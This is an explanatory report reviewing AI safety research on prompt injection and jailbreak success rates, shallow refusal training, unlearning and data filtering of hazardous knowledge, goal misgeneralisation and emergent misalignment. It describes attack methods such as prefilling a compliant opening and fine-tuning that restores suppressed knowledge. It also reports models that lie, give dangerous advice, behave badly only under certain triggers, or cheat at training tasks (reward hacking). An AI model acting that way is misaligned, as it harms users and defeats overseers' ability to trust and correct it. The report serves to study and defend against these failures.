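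Human attackers also learn from each refusal and improve their attempts. Their early attempts could therefore succeed less than 6.7% of the time, and they could still have a 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A benchmark that replays a fixed list of attacks can't measure this improvement.

### Did the trend continue in 2026?

For Anthropic's models it did. The table shows published success rates for prompt injection.

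| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's first benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer screen, without filters | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

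Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade. The newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Earlier, in June, Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, according to Anthropic.

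Resistance to attack depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a screen, the attack success rate was 78.6% without filters and 57.1% with them. By July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a remarkable improvement if it holds up outside the test. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. Attackers don't choose situations at random, so the rate in practice could be higher.

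Better training accounts for only part of such gains. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 is unusually informative here because it reports results for two models with and without filters. The table converts the card's scores into the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Setting | Sonnet 4 alone | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4 with filters | Sonnet 4.5 with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, messages and documents | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
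| Operating a computer | 25.7 | 22.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Using software tools | 9.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The newer model was better in every setting without filters. With filters, its advantage disappeared for operating a computer and almost disappeared for software tools, probably because the filters were already catching the attacks it had learned to resist. The training and the filters overlap, so adding their separate improvements would overstate the protection.

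It is hard to tell whether the rest of the industry improved at the same pace. In a May 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of access and no figures for repeated attempts, and that Google published no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3. In the late 2025 tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had done worse than Opus 4.5, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

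The UK AI Security Institute measures something closer to refusal in the everyday sense. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and record how long the search takes. They have found one in every system they have tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, because a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first system but the second required a new attack. The institute credits this progress to extra monitoring and quick repairs as well as training, and it found much less progress on other topics and at some other companies. In February 2026 it also introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of how hard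 a system is to attack.

### Why refusal is shallow

These failures occur partly because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found this by comparing safety-trained models with their base models, token by token. Simply making a base model more likely to open with a refusal could also make it look about as safe as a safety-trained one.

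A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology will normally continue as a refusal. Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and completes the refusal in 98% of those cases. If training raises the 5% to 99% and changes nothing else, the model will refuse 97% of the time. Training therefore has little to correct in the later tokens. RLHF also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, which probably strengthens the effect, since changing a few tokens incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole reply.

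Such a model does well in ordinary tests but has had little training in stopping once a reply has begun to comply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes how attackers exploit this, either by searching for inputs that make a cooperative opening likely or by supplying the opening themselves where the software allows it. Defenders can also use the opening's influence on the rest of the reply. Some methods protect only the first two or five tokens, which adds little overhead and can keep the whole reply safe.

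A model seems to keep detecting harmful content even when it doesn't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies, then examined the network's internal state at that point. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful from harmless content. A defence can use this signal to stop a harmful reply partway through.

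*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) instead trains the model to write a short assessment of the request and then a decision, which governs the rest of the reply. This spreads the effect of training across the assessment, with a peak around the decision. The method resembles OpenAI's deliberative alignment. *ShallowDefend* describes safety training in current models as shallow, but cites the 2024 research for this. It is an open question whether that description fits the newest commercial models, which write out their reasoning and are trained against attacks.

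### Is imperfect refusal worth its cost?

Even when refusal works, it turns away some students, doctors and security researchers. A model that judges a request by its wording can also refuse people because they were frank about what they want. Safe-completion reduces these problems, but a biologist who needs the operational details still won't get them.

The argument for refusal training is that most people who might misuse a model are neither experts nor very persistent. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own specialists to develop a comparable attack. Even if the model complies, its answer may be wrong or too technical to use. After a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the outputs from that model contained only general information from public sources. According to SecurityWeek, the company's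 wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got round the safeguards to produce dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, but the company was checking its own product and is least likely to notice the attacks that matter most.

A stronger objection is that attacks can spread. Finding a universal jailbreak took seven hours, but once it is published, a novice can copy it in a minute, and the protection then depends on how quickly the company fixes the weakness. How much a given refusal rate helps also depends on the kind of harm. Stopping 95% of requests for help with scams would prevent a lot of fraud, but if the wrong person gets help with biological weapons even once, the harm could outweigh the benefit of thousands of refusals.

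The institute argues for safeguards because they can give governments and defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually reach models with poor safeguards or none. Strong refusal in the most capable models can delay when that ability becomes cheap and widely available. On this view, refusal doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile, but its value depends on how people use the extra time.

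## Does training remove dangerous capabilities or only suppress them?

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still contain the explanation. Refusal training mainly changes how replies begin, so what the model learned about viruses in pre-training probably stays in its weights. Removing that knowledge would be a stronger safeguard, because no jailbreak can extract what the model doesn't have. Most attempts to remove it after pre-training have only hidden it. Leaving the material out of the training data works considerably better for scientific facts, though it also has gaps.

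### How to tell suppression from removal

A suppressed capability is hidden but recoverable, while a removed one has to be learned again. The model answers an ordinary test equally poorly in both cases, so researchers try to recover the capability by rephrasing the question, asking it in another language, or briefly fine-tuning the model and asking again. According to the 2025 Report, unlearning should ideally withstand all three.

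Fine-tuning is the most revealing of these tests, but it can teach a model new capabilities as well as uncover suppressed ones. A model that answers virology questions after fine-tuning on virology papers may have learned the answers from those papers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the founding year of the World Health Organization is 1948 or 1949. (It is 1948.) Imagine training one model in the real world and another in a world where the answer is 1949, then unlearning the fact in both. The fact is gone only if nobody could work out from the weights which model came from which world. In symbols,

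I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require a standard this strict, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach does little harm. They still aim for it because researchers struggle to measure how hard the knowledge is to reach and have tended to overestimate the difficulty.

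### Does the amount of data settle the question?

The small amount of human feedback, compared with the trillions of data points in pre-training, is only weak evidence that feedback can't remove harmful knowledge. Small amounts of data can greatly change a model's behaviour. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used at most 3,200 short passages to lower a model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 70% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Only a small share of the pre-training data concerns any one dangerous subject, so the total is also the wrong figure to compare with. But more feedback would not necessarily help, because even ideal RLHF leaves some probability on every answer that was possible before.

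If a hundred examples restore a model's knowledge of a whole field, the model must have kept most of that knowledge, because so few examples couldn't have contained all of it.

### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind or is closely related to it, and leave out anything too sensitive.

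The same paper introduced an unlearning method initially called CUT. Later studies use a close relative called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Both methods need two sets of text. The "forget" set covers the dangerous subject, using research papers for biology and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for hacking. The "retain" set consists of Wikipedia articles, which stand in for everything the model should still know. The developer also keeps an unchanged copy of the model as a reference.

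When a model reads a passage, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the passage is about. Unlearning pushes the activations for forget texts away from their original values and holds those for retain texts in place.

CUT pushes the model's activations away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. To find this direction, the researchers give the model one sentence describing it as a novice at something like bioterrorism and another describing it as an expert, then subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. RMU pushes in a random direction instead. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such changes as unstructured and proposes a more selective version.

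Training makes the following total as small as possible:

forget loss = average over forget texts of (new activations − old activations − push)²

retain loss = average over retain texts of (new activations − old activations)²

total = forget loss + α × retain loss

In these formulas for CUT, the squares are summed over all the numbers in the list, and α is the weight the developer gives to preserving other knowledge. Suppose the push lowers a single number by 2 and α is 1.

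| What training does to that number | Forget loss | Retain loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lowers it by 2 for all texts | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowers it by 1 for all texts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowers it by 2 for forget texts only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the goal, but the network can reach it only if it can tell the two kinds of text apart. Where it can't, training damages some harmless knowledge and leaves some hazardous knowledge usable.

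These formulas reward the network for processing certain texts differently, and nothing in them refers to facts. Li and colleagues also changed the weights in only three layers, so the other layers kept whatever they had stored. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the changes RMU makes are not interpretable, so nobody can check the result by reading the weights, and only experiments can show what RMU did.

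### What a score near chance means

Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues tested their method on two open-weight models and used MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to physics, to check whether the models had also lost other knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
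| Zephyr-7B, before and after | 65.5%, 29.3% | 42.9%, 24.9% | 58.5%, 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before and after | 76.3%, 30.9% | 45.8%, 29.2% | 72.9%, 69.0% |

If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, a score of s% means that it can answer (s − 25)/75 of the questions without guessing. By this measure, the share of biology questions that Zephyr-7B could answer without guessing fell from 54% to 6%.

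Other results also looked like removal. Li and colleagues trained probes to identify the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer two test questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

But the models could have scored this low and still contained the facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that knew no biology but was good at exams could score well above 25%. Scores close to 25%, along with the gibberish, suggest that unlearning had disrupted the way the models handled the subject.

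### How the knowledge came back

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. They then attacked the resulting models by searching for effective prompts and by tampering with the models themselves, mostly through fine-tuning. The table gives scores on hazardous biology for five of the methods, along with a score out of ten for conversation quality.

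| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

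After fine-tuning, the model unlearned with RMU regained 31 of the 44 percentage points it had lost, and the model unlearned with erasure of language memory regained all of its lost points. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Prompting alone recovered far less, which helps explain why unlearning had looked so effective in tests that relied on it. Tamper attack resistance was the only method that resisted tampering, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation.

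Some of the fine-tuning examples came from biology papers, so they could in principle have taught the model a little biology. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) makes that explanation much less plausible. It fine-tuned models on general web text after unlearning with RMU and another method. The models' biology scores returned to about the original level, in most cases within 100 steps.

Deeb and Roger address the problem more directly. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts, four-fifths of the total, and tested it on the remaining 157. Because the facts were independent, any improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge the model already had. With all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, the model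 recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on a four-choice test, 88% recovery means a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original's lead over random guessing. That is still most of the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what they had tried to remove.

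The result was different for facts the model had learned during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then applied unlearning methods to remove them. Retraining recovered less than 35% with two of the three methods, but the rate stayed high with RMU. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove because it changes the network less deeply. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them can therefore overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pre-training. Deeb and Roger tried only one such set of facts, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

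In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues summarize research on open-weight models as showing that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. The experiments support this for the methods they tested. However, they mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions, so they are stronger evidence that facts return than that a model regains the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

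### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the model's knowledge fell slightly overall but more in subjects close to the target. Zephyr-7B kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. These were introductory questions that a nursing student or a network administrator might need to answer. Wikipedia is poorly suited to preventing this loss because it contains little that would teach the model to distinguish ordinary virology from the hazardous kind. The researchers had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but found that using them helped the model relearn what it was meant to forget.

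They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss. For subjects that defenders need as much as attackers do, they suggest giving the public the unlearned model and keeping the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Experts would then keep the capabilities they need, but someone would have to decide who qualifies for access.

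Work on reducing the damage has continued. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) is more precise than RMU. In both Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B, it led to lower scores on hazardous biology and computer security and slightly higher scores on general knowledge. But a low score before any attack is not evidence that a capability has been removed, as RMU's history shows.

### What the editions call it

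The 2025 Report says in its key points that current methods "tend to suppress rather than eliminate" harmful capabilities. A single row of the 2026 Report's table of safeguards describes unlearning both as training meant to "actively suppress" harmful capabilities and as a targeted way of "removing" them. It adds that current algorithms are not always robust and can have unintended effects.

The 2025 wording fits the evidence better. In the experiments on knowledge from pre-training, removal almost never worked in a model that remained useful. A policymaker who reads only the table in the 2026 edition could conclude that removal usually works and sometimes fails, although the accompanying text also refers to suppressing abilities and notes that doing so robustly has been difficult.

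### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The 2026 Report states that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later. This claim comes from a study by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model, and varied what the data contained.

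The filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained few enough of these terms to pass without further checks. A second, smaller model then judged whether each remaining document was about hazardous biology, since an article on food hygiene can mention pathogens without being about them. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

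The researchers tried the filter at two strengths. The strong version skipped the second stage and removed every suspicious document, or 8.4% of the pre-training data and 9.4% of the data in a final phase that uses more specialised material. In that final phase, the weak version used the second model to identify harmless documents and keep them, so it removed only 5% of the data.

Filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the biology questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model assessed each option separately and couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

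The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with representation rerouting, used alone and with latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than the others. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps at most, and often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also quickly undid the rerouting, but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

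The tenfold figure therefore refers to how much fine-tuning a model withstands, not to how often attacks occur or succeed. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many people could afford to rent.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the real obstacle for an attacker would be finding good data, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000. But Li and colleagues give that figure for the questions, which experts had to write. The biology documents in the forget set came from published papers, which are much cheaper to collect. The argument is stronger for secret or unwritten knowledge, which an attacker can't download.

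### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another language model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Adding representation rerouting largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the passages. This matters more now that many AI systems can search the web, though an attacker could also find such easily available information without the model.

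As well as filtering the training data, the researchers tried adding false biology to it. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also has to be done before pre-training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pay to pre-train it again on filtered data. Unlearning can be applied to the finished model, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

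The experiment leaves some doubt about the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the hazardous biology questions, and none of their models had the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A better attack than theirs might also recover more of the dangerous capability.

### Why filtering works better on facts than on habits

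Filtering seems to do little against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. In two earlier studies, such filtering sometimes made models easier to jailbreak after safety training. One explanation is that a model needs to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

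O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A laboratory method depends on particular details that appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of those documents. But a model can be cruel if it knows ordinary words and understands that people have feelings, and a filter would have to remove much of human writing to prevent that.

The distinction between facts and tendencies explains the results more clearly than the International AI Safety Report's contrasts between complex and simple behaviours or between broad domains and narrow behaviours. Toxicity is not narrow, because it appears in every kind of text, and a single dangerous fact may be simple but easy to filter out if only a few documents contain it. However, O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation.

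### New results in 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which appeared after the 2026 Report's evidence cutoff, tested removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. If a history of a town contains two sentences on how its doctors treated cholera, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole text, but a token filter can remove just those sentences. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did and harmed other abilities less.

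Filtering also worked better as models grew. For the largest ones, reaching a given level of medical ability would take about 7,000 times as much computing power with the filter as without it. This result eases the worry that imperfect filters will fail at scale, as does the finding that filtering can tolerate labelling errors when there is enough pre-training. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still train filtered models to behave well on medical topics, which counts against the idea that a model has to know a subject to handle it safely.

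*DETER* (November 2026) suppresses learning about a subject during pre-training. It measures resistance by how much biomedical text a model must be trained on to match an unfiltered one. By this measure, suppression made the knowledge substantially harder to acquire than either filtering alone or unlearning afterwards, with limited damage to other abilities. The method appears to make the learning itself harder, whereas a filtered model lacks the knowledge but can still learn it normally. For someone worried about attackers, how hard the knowledge is to acquire may matter more than whether the method is better described as "suppression" or "removal".

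Unlearning after pre-training has made less progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still lists fine-tuning and jailbreaks as the two main weaknesses of unlearning. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this is because it is easier for training to build something that blocks the knowledge than to erase it. To stop such blocks from forming, the paper's method limits which parts of the network can become unusually active. It outperformed earlier methods in the paper's experiments. RMU also looked robust in its first tests, so independent researchers still need to test these newer methods with their own attacks.

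### Can harmless skills add up to a harmful one?

Even perfect removal might not be enough. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it has kept. Suppose a developer removed everything a model had learned about phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over their passwords. The model could still write a convincing letter from a bank and build a login page, because honest businesses need both. Someone could ask for each separately and use them together for phishing.

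The 2025 Report leaves this question open, and the experiments described here don't settle it, because WMDP mostly tests what a model knows and not whether it can complete a project. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into a weapon. A model may also be able to work out the knowledge it is missing despite a low score.

The objection is probably more serious for hacking than for biology. Much of hacking is reasoning about code the model can see, so removing facts about past attacks may achieve little. Biology depends more on experimental results, such as how a particular virus behaved in a particular laboratory, which a model can't work out from general knowledge. Removing or filtering such facts should therefore be more useful in biology. But the open-book results show that a filtered model can still use those facts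 when given them.

A developer could respond by removing the harmless ingredients as well. Barez and colleagues object that this would badly affect beneficial uses, and in the phishing example the model could no longer write letters or build websites. They consider unlearning better suited to privacy, where the aim is to delete identifiable pieces of data, such as one person's address, that can't be reconstructed from other facts.

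### Testing for hidden capabilities

A model that scores at chance on hazardous questions may lack the information to answer them, or it may need only a short round of fine-tuning to answer them well. The 2025 Report calls this a challenge for governance, because a regulator who only asks the model questions can't tell which is the case.

Che and colleagues propose that evaluators test models by tampering with them. In 64 of the 65 model versions they studied, fine-tuning brought out at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried attacks it had kept secret from the researchers who trained the models, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, even from a model whose weights it will never publish. All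 65 were versions of Llama 3 8B, so the relationship could be weaker in other models.

If the knowledge comes back quickly in such a test, the original training had only suppressed it. Failing to recover it is less conclusive, because the evaluator may have used too little data or the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss hidden knowledge if each fact were stored in a different part of the network. They checked a related case by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining then raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

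How much suppression matters depends on who can change the model. When a model runs on a company's own servers, users can usually change only the prompt, and changing the prompt recovered just 8 points from RMU in the experiment by Che and colleagues. Suppression is a useful barrier there, but a weaker one if the company lets customers fine-tune the model or if somebody steals the weights. Anyone can run the fine-tuning test on an open-weight model. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly didn't include tampering, and a developer that skips this step can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

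## Does good behaviour learned in training carry over to new situations?

Even if raters never made a mistake and always agreed, a model trained on their feedback could still behave badly later, because a limited set of examples usually fits more than one lesson. When a model learns the wrong lesson from correct feedback, and the mistake shows only in new situations, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. The 2026 Report treats this as a separate challenge from flawed feedback.

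### The coin at the end of the level

The Report's example is an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained to play the video game CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In the game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns points only by reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

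The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for doing what the researchers wanted. But in the training levels, going to the coin and going right led to the same place, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a case in which the reward is low in the new setting and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where τ is the path the system takes. The left side is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is just a mechanism that nobody has optimised for anything. An agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle doesn't meet the definition, but one that runs neatly past the coin to the far wall does. The distinction matters because an incompetent system can cause only accidents, while a competent one can do much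 more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who only counted coins might have concluded that the agent was mediocre at collecting them, when it wasn't seeking them at all.

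The table shows why training didn't correct the mistake. It assumes a perfect player, and it uses the baseline figure as the chance that a player who always goes right will hit a moved coin by accident.

| Training levels with a moved coin | Average reward for going to the coin | Average reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.91 |
| All | 10 | 5.55 |

If the coin never moves, the two strategies earn exactly the same reward, so more training of the same kind can't favour one over the other. Moving it in 2% of levels reduces the wrong strategy's reward by less than 1%, yet Langosco and colleagues found that this was enough to improve the results greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them in any part of it. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near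 the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

Sometimes the training doesn't determine what the model should learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the developers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training indicated which one mattered.

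These experiments used small networks in arcade games, which are very different from chatbots, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The problem also occurs outside games. OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

### Languages that training barely covers

Refusal training leaves a similar ambiguity. If nearly all the harmful requests in the data are in English, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" fit the data about equally well. Chatbots behave worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Many of these languages are spoken mainly in the Global South, so the users with the weakest protection are often in countries with little influence over how companies train the models.

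The finding has two possible explanations. A model may understand Swahili too poorly to notice that a request is harmful, in which case its instructions are probably poor as well. Or it may understand the request and give competent instructions, because its knowledge carried over from English but its refusals did not. The second case would be the same kind of failure as running past the coin, and it is much more dangerous. A test that only counts how often the model complies can't distinguish the two, so testers also need to check whether the answers would work.

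Adding safety examples in more languages is like moving the coin during training. It should help, but developers can only do this for differences they have thought of, and some are less obvious than language.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

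The original experiment had two controls. One model learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. One interpretation is that training also teaches the model what kind of character would write such a reply, and someone who secretly puts flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too.

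OpenAI researchers found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All the resulting models became misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder to find in a large data set.

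The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model saw no examples of bad answers and only received a higher score when its own answers were wrong. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something already in the model. They found a candidate in GPT-4o, an internal pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

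Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues confirm that such repairs work on standard questions, but they also asked questions that resembled the training data, for instance by requiring the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Standard questions | Questions with a cue from training |
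|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a good purpose | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0 | 0.41% |

Mixing harmless data with the bad data mostly hid the problem. The model learned to behave badly in one context and well in others, much as a backdoored model does. Adding the harmless data afterwards worked far better, and the remaining misaligned answers (0.41%) came from only two of the eight questions. An ordinary topic can trigger the bad behaviour. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

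The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in two GPT models and two large Qwen models. Alignment fell in all four after training on the insecure code.

A few per cent of misaligned answers, however, may show only that unusual fine-tuning disturbs a model, so it isn't enough to show that the model has learned malice from malicious data. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. By the usual criteria, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used insecure code. Unusual fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the rates of 20% or more with a coding cue, which rose with the proportion of insecure code. But if it does explain the lower rates,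 developers arguably have a bigger problem, because even harmless data can have side effects.

### When cheating spreads

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but reward hacking occurs in ordinary training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat in the company's production training environments also became misaligned in unrelated ways. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in some settings but still behaved badly in others, which they called context-dependent misalignment.

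Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the problem. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits the behaviour, such as one saying that cheating is allowed on this task. A model that then cheats has broken no rule, so training no longer teaches it to associate cheating with being a rule-breaker. The developer removes the instruction when deploying the model. The idea resembles the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code.

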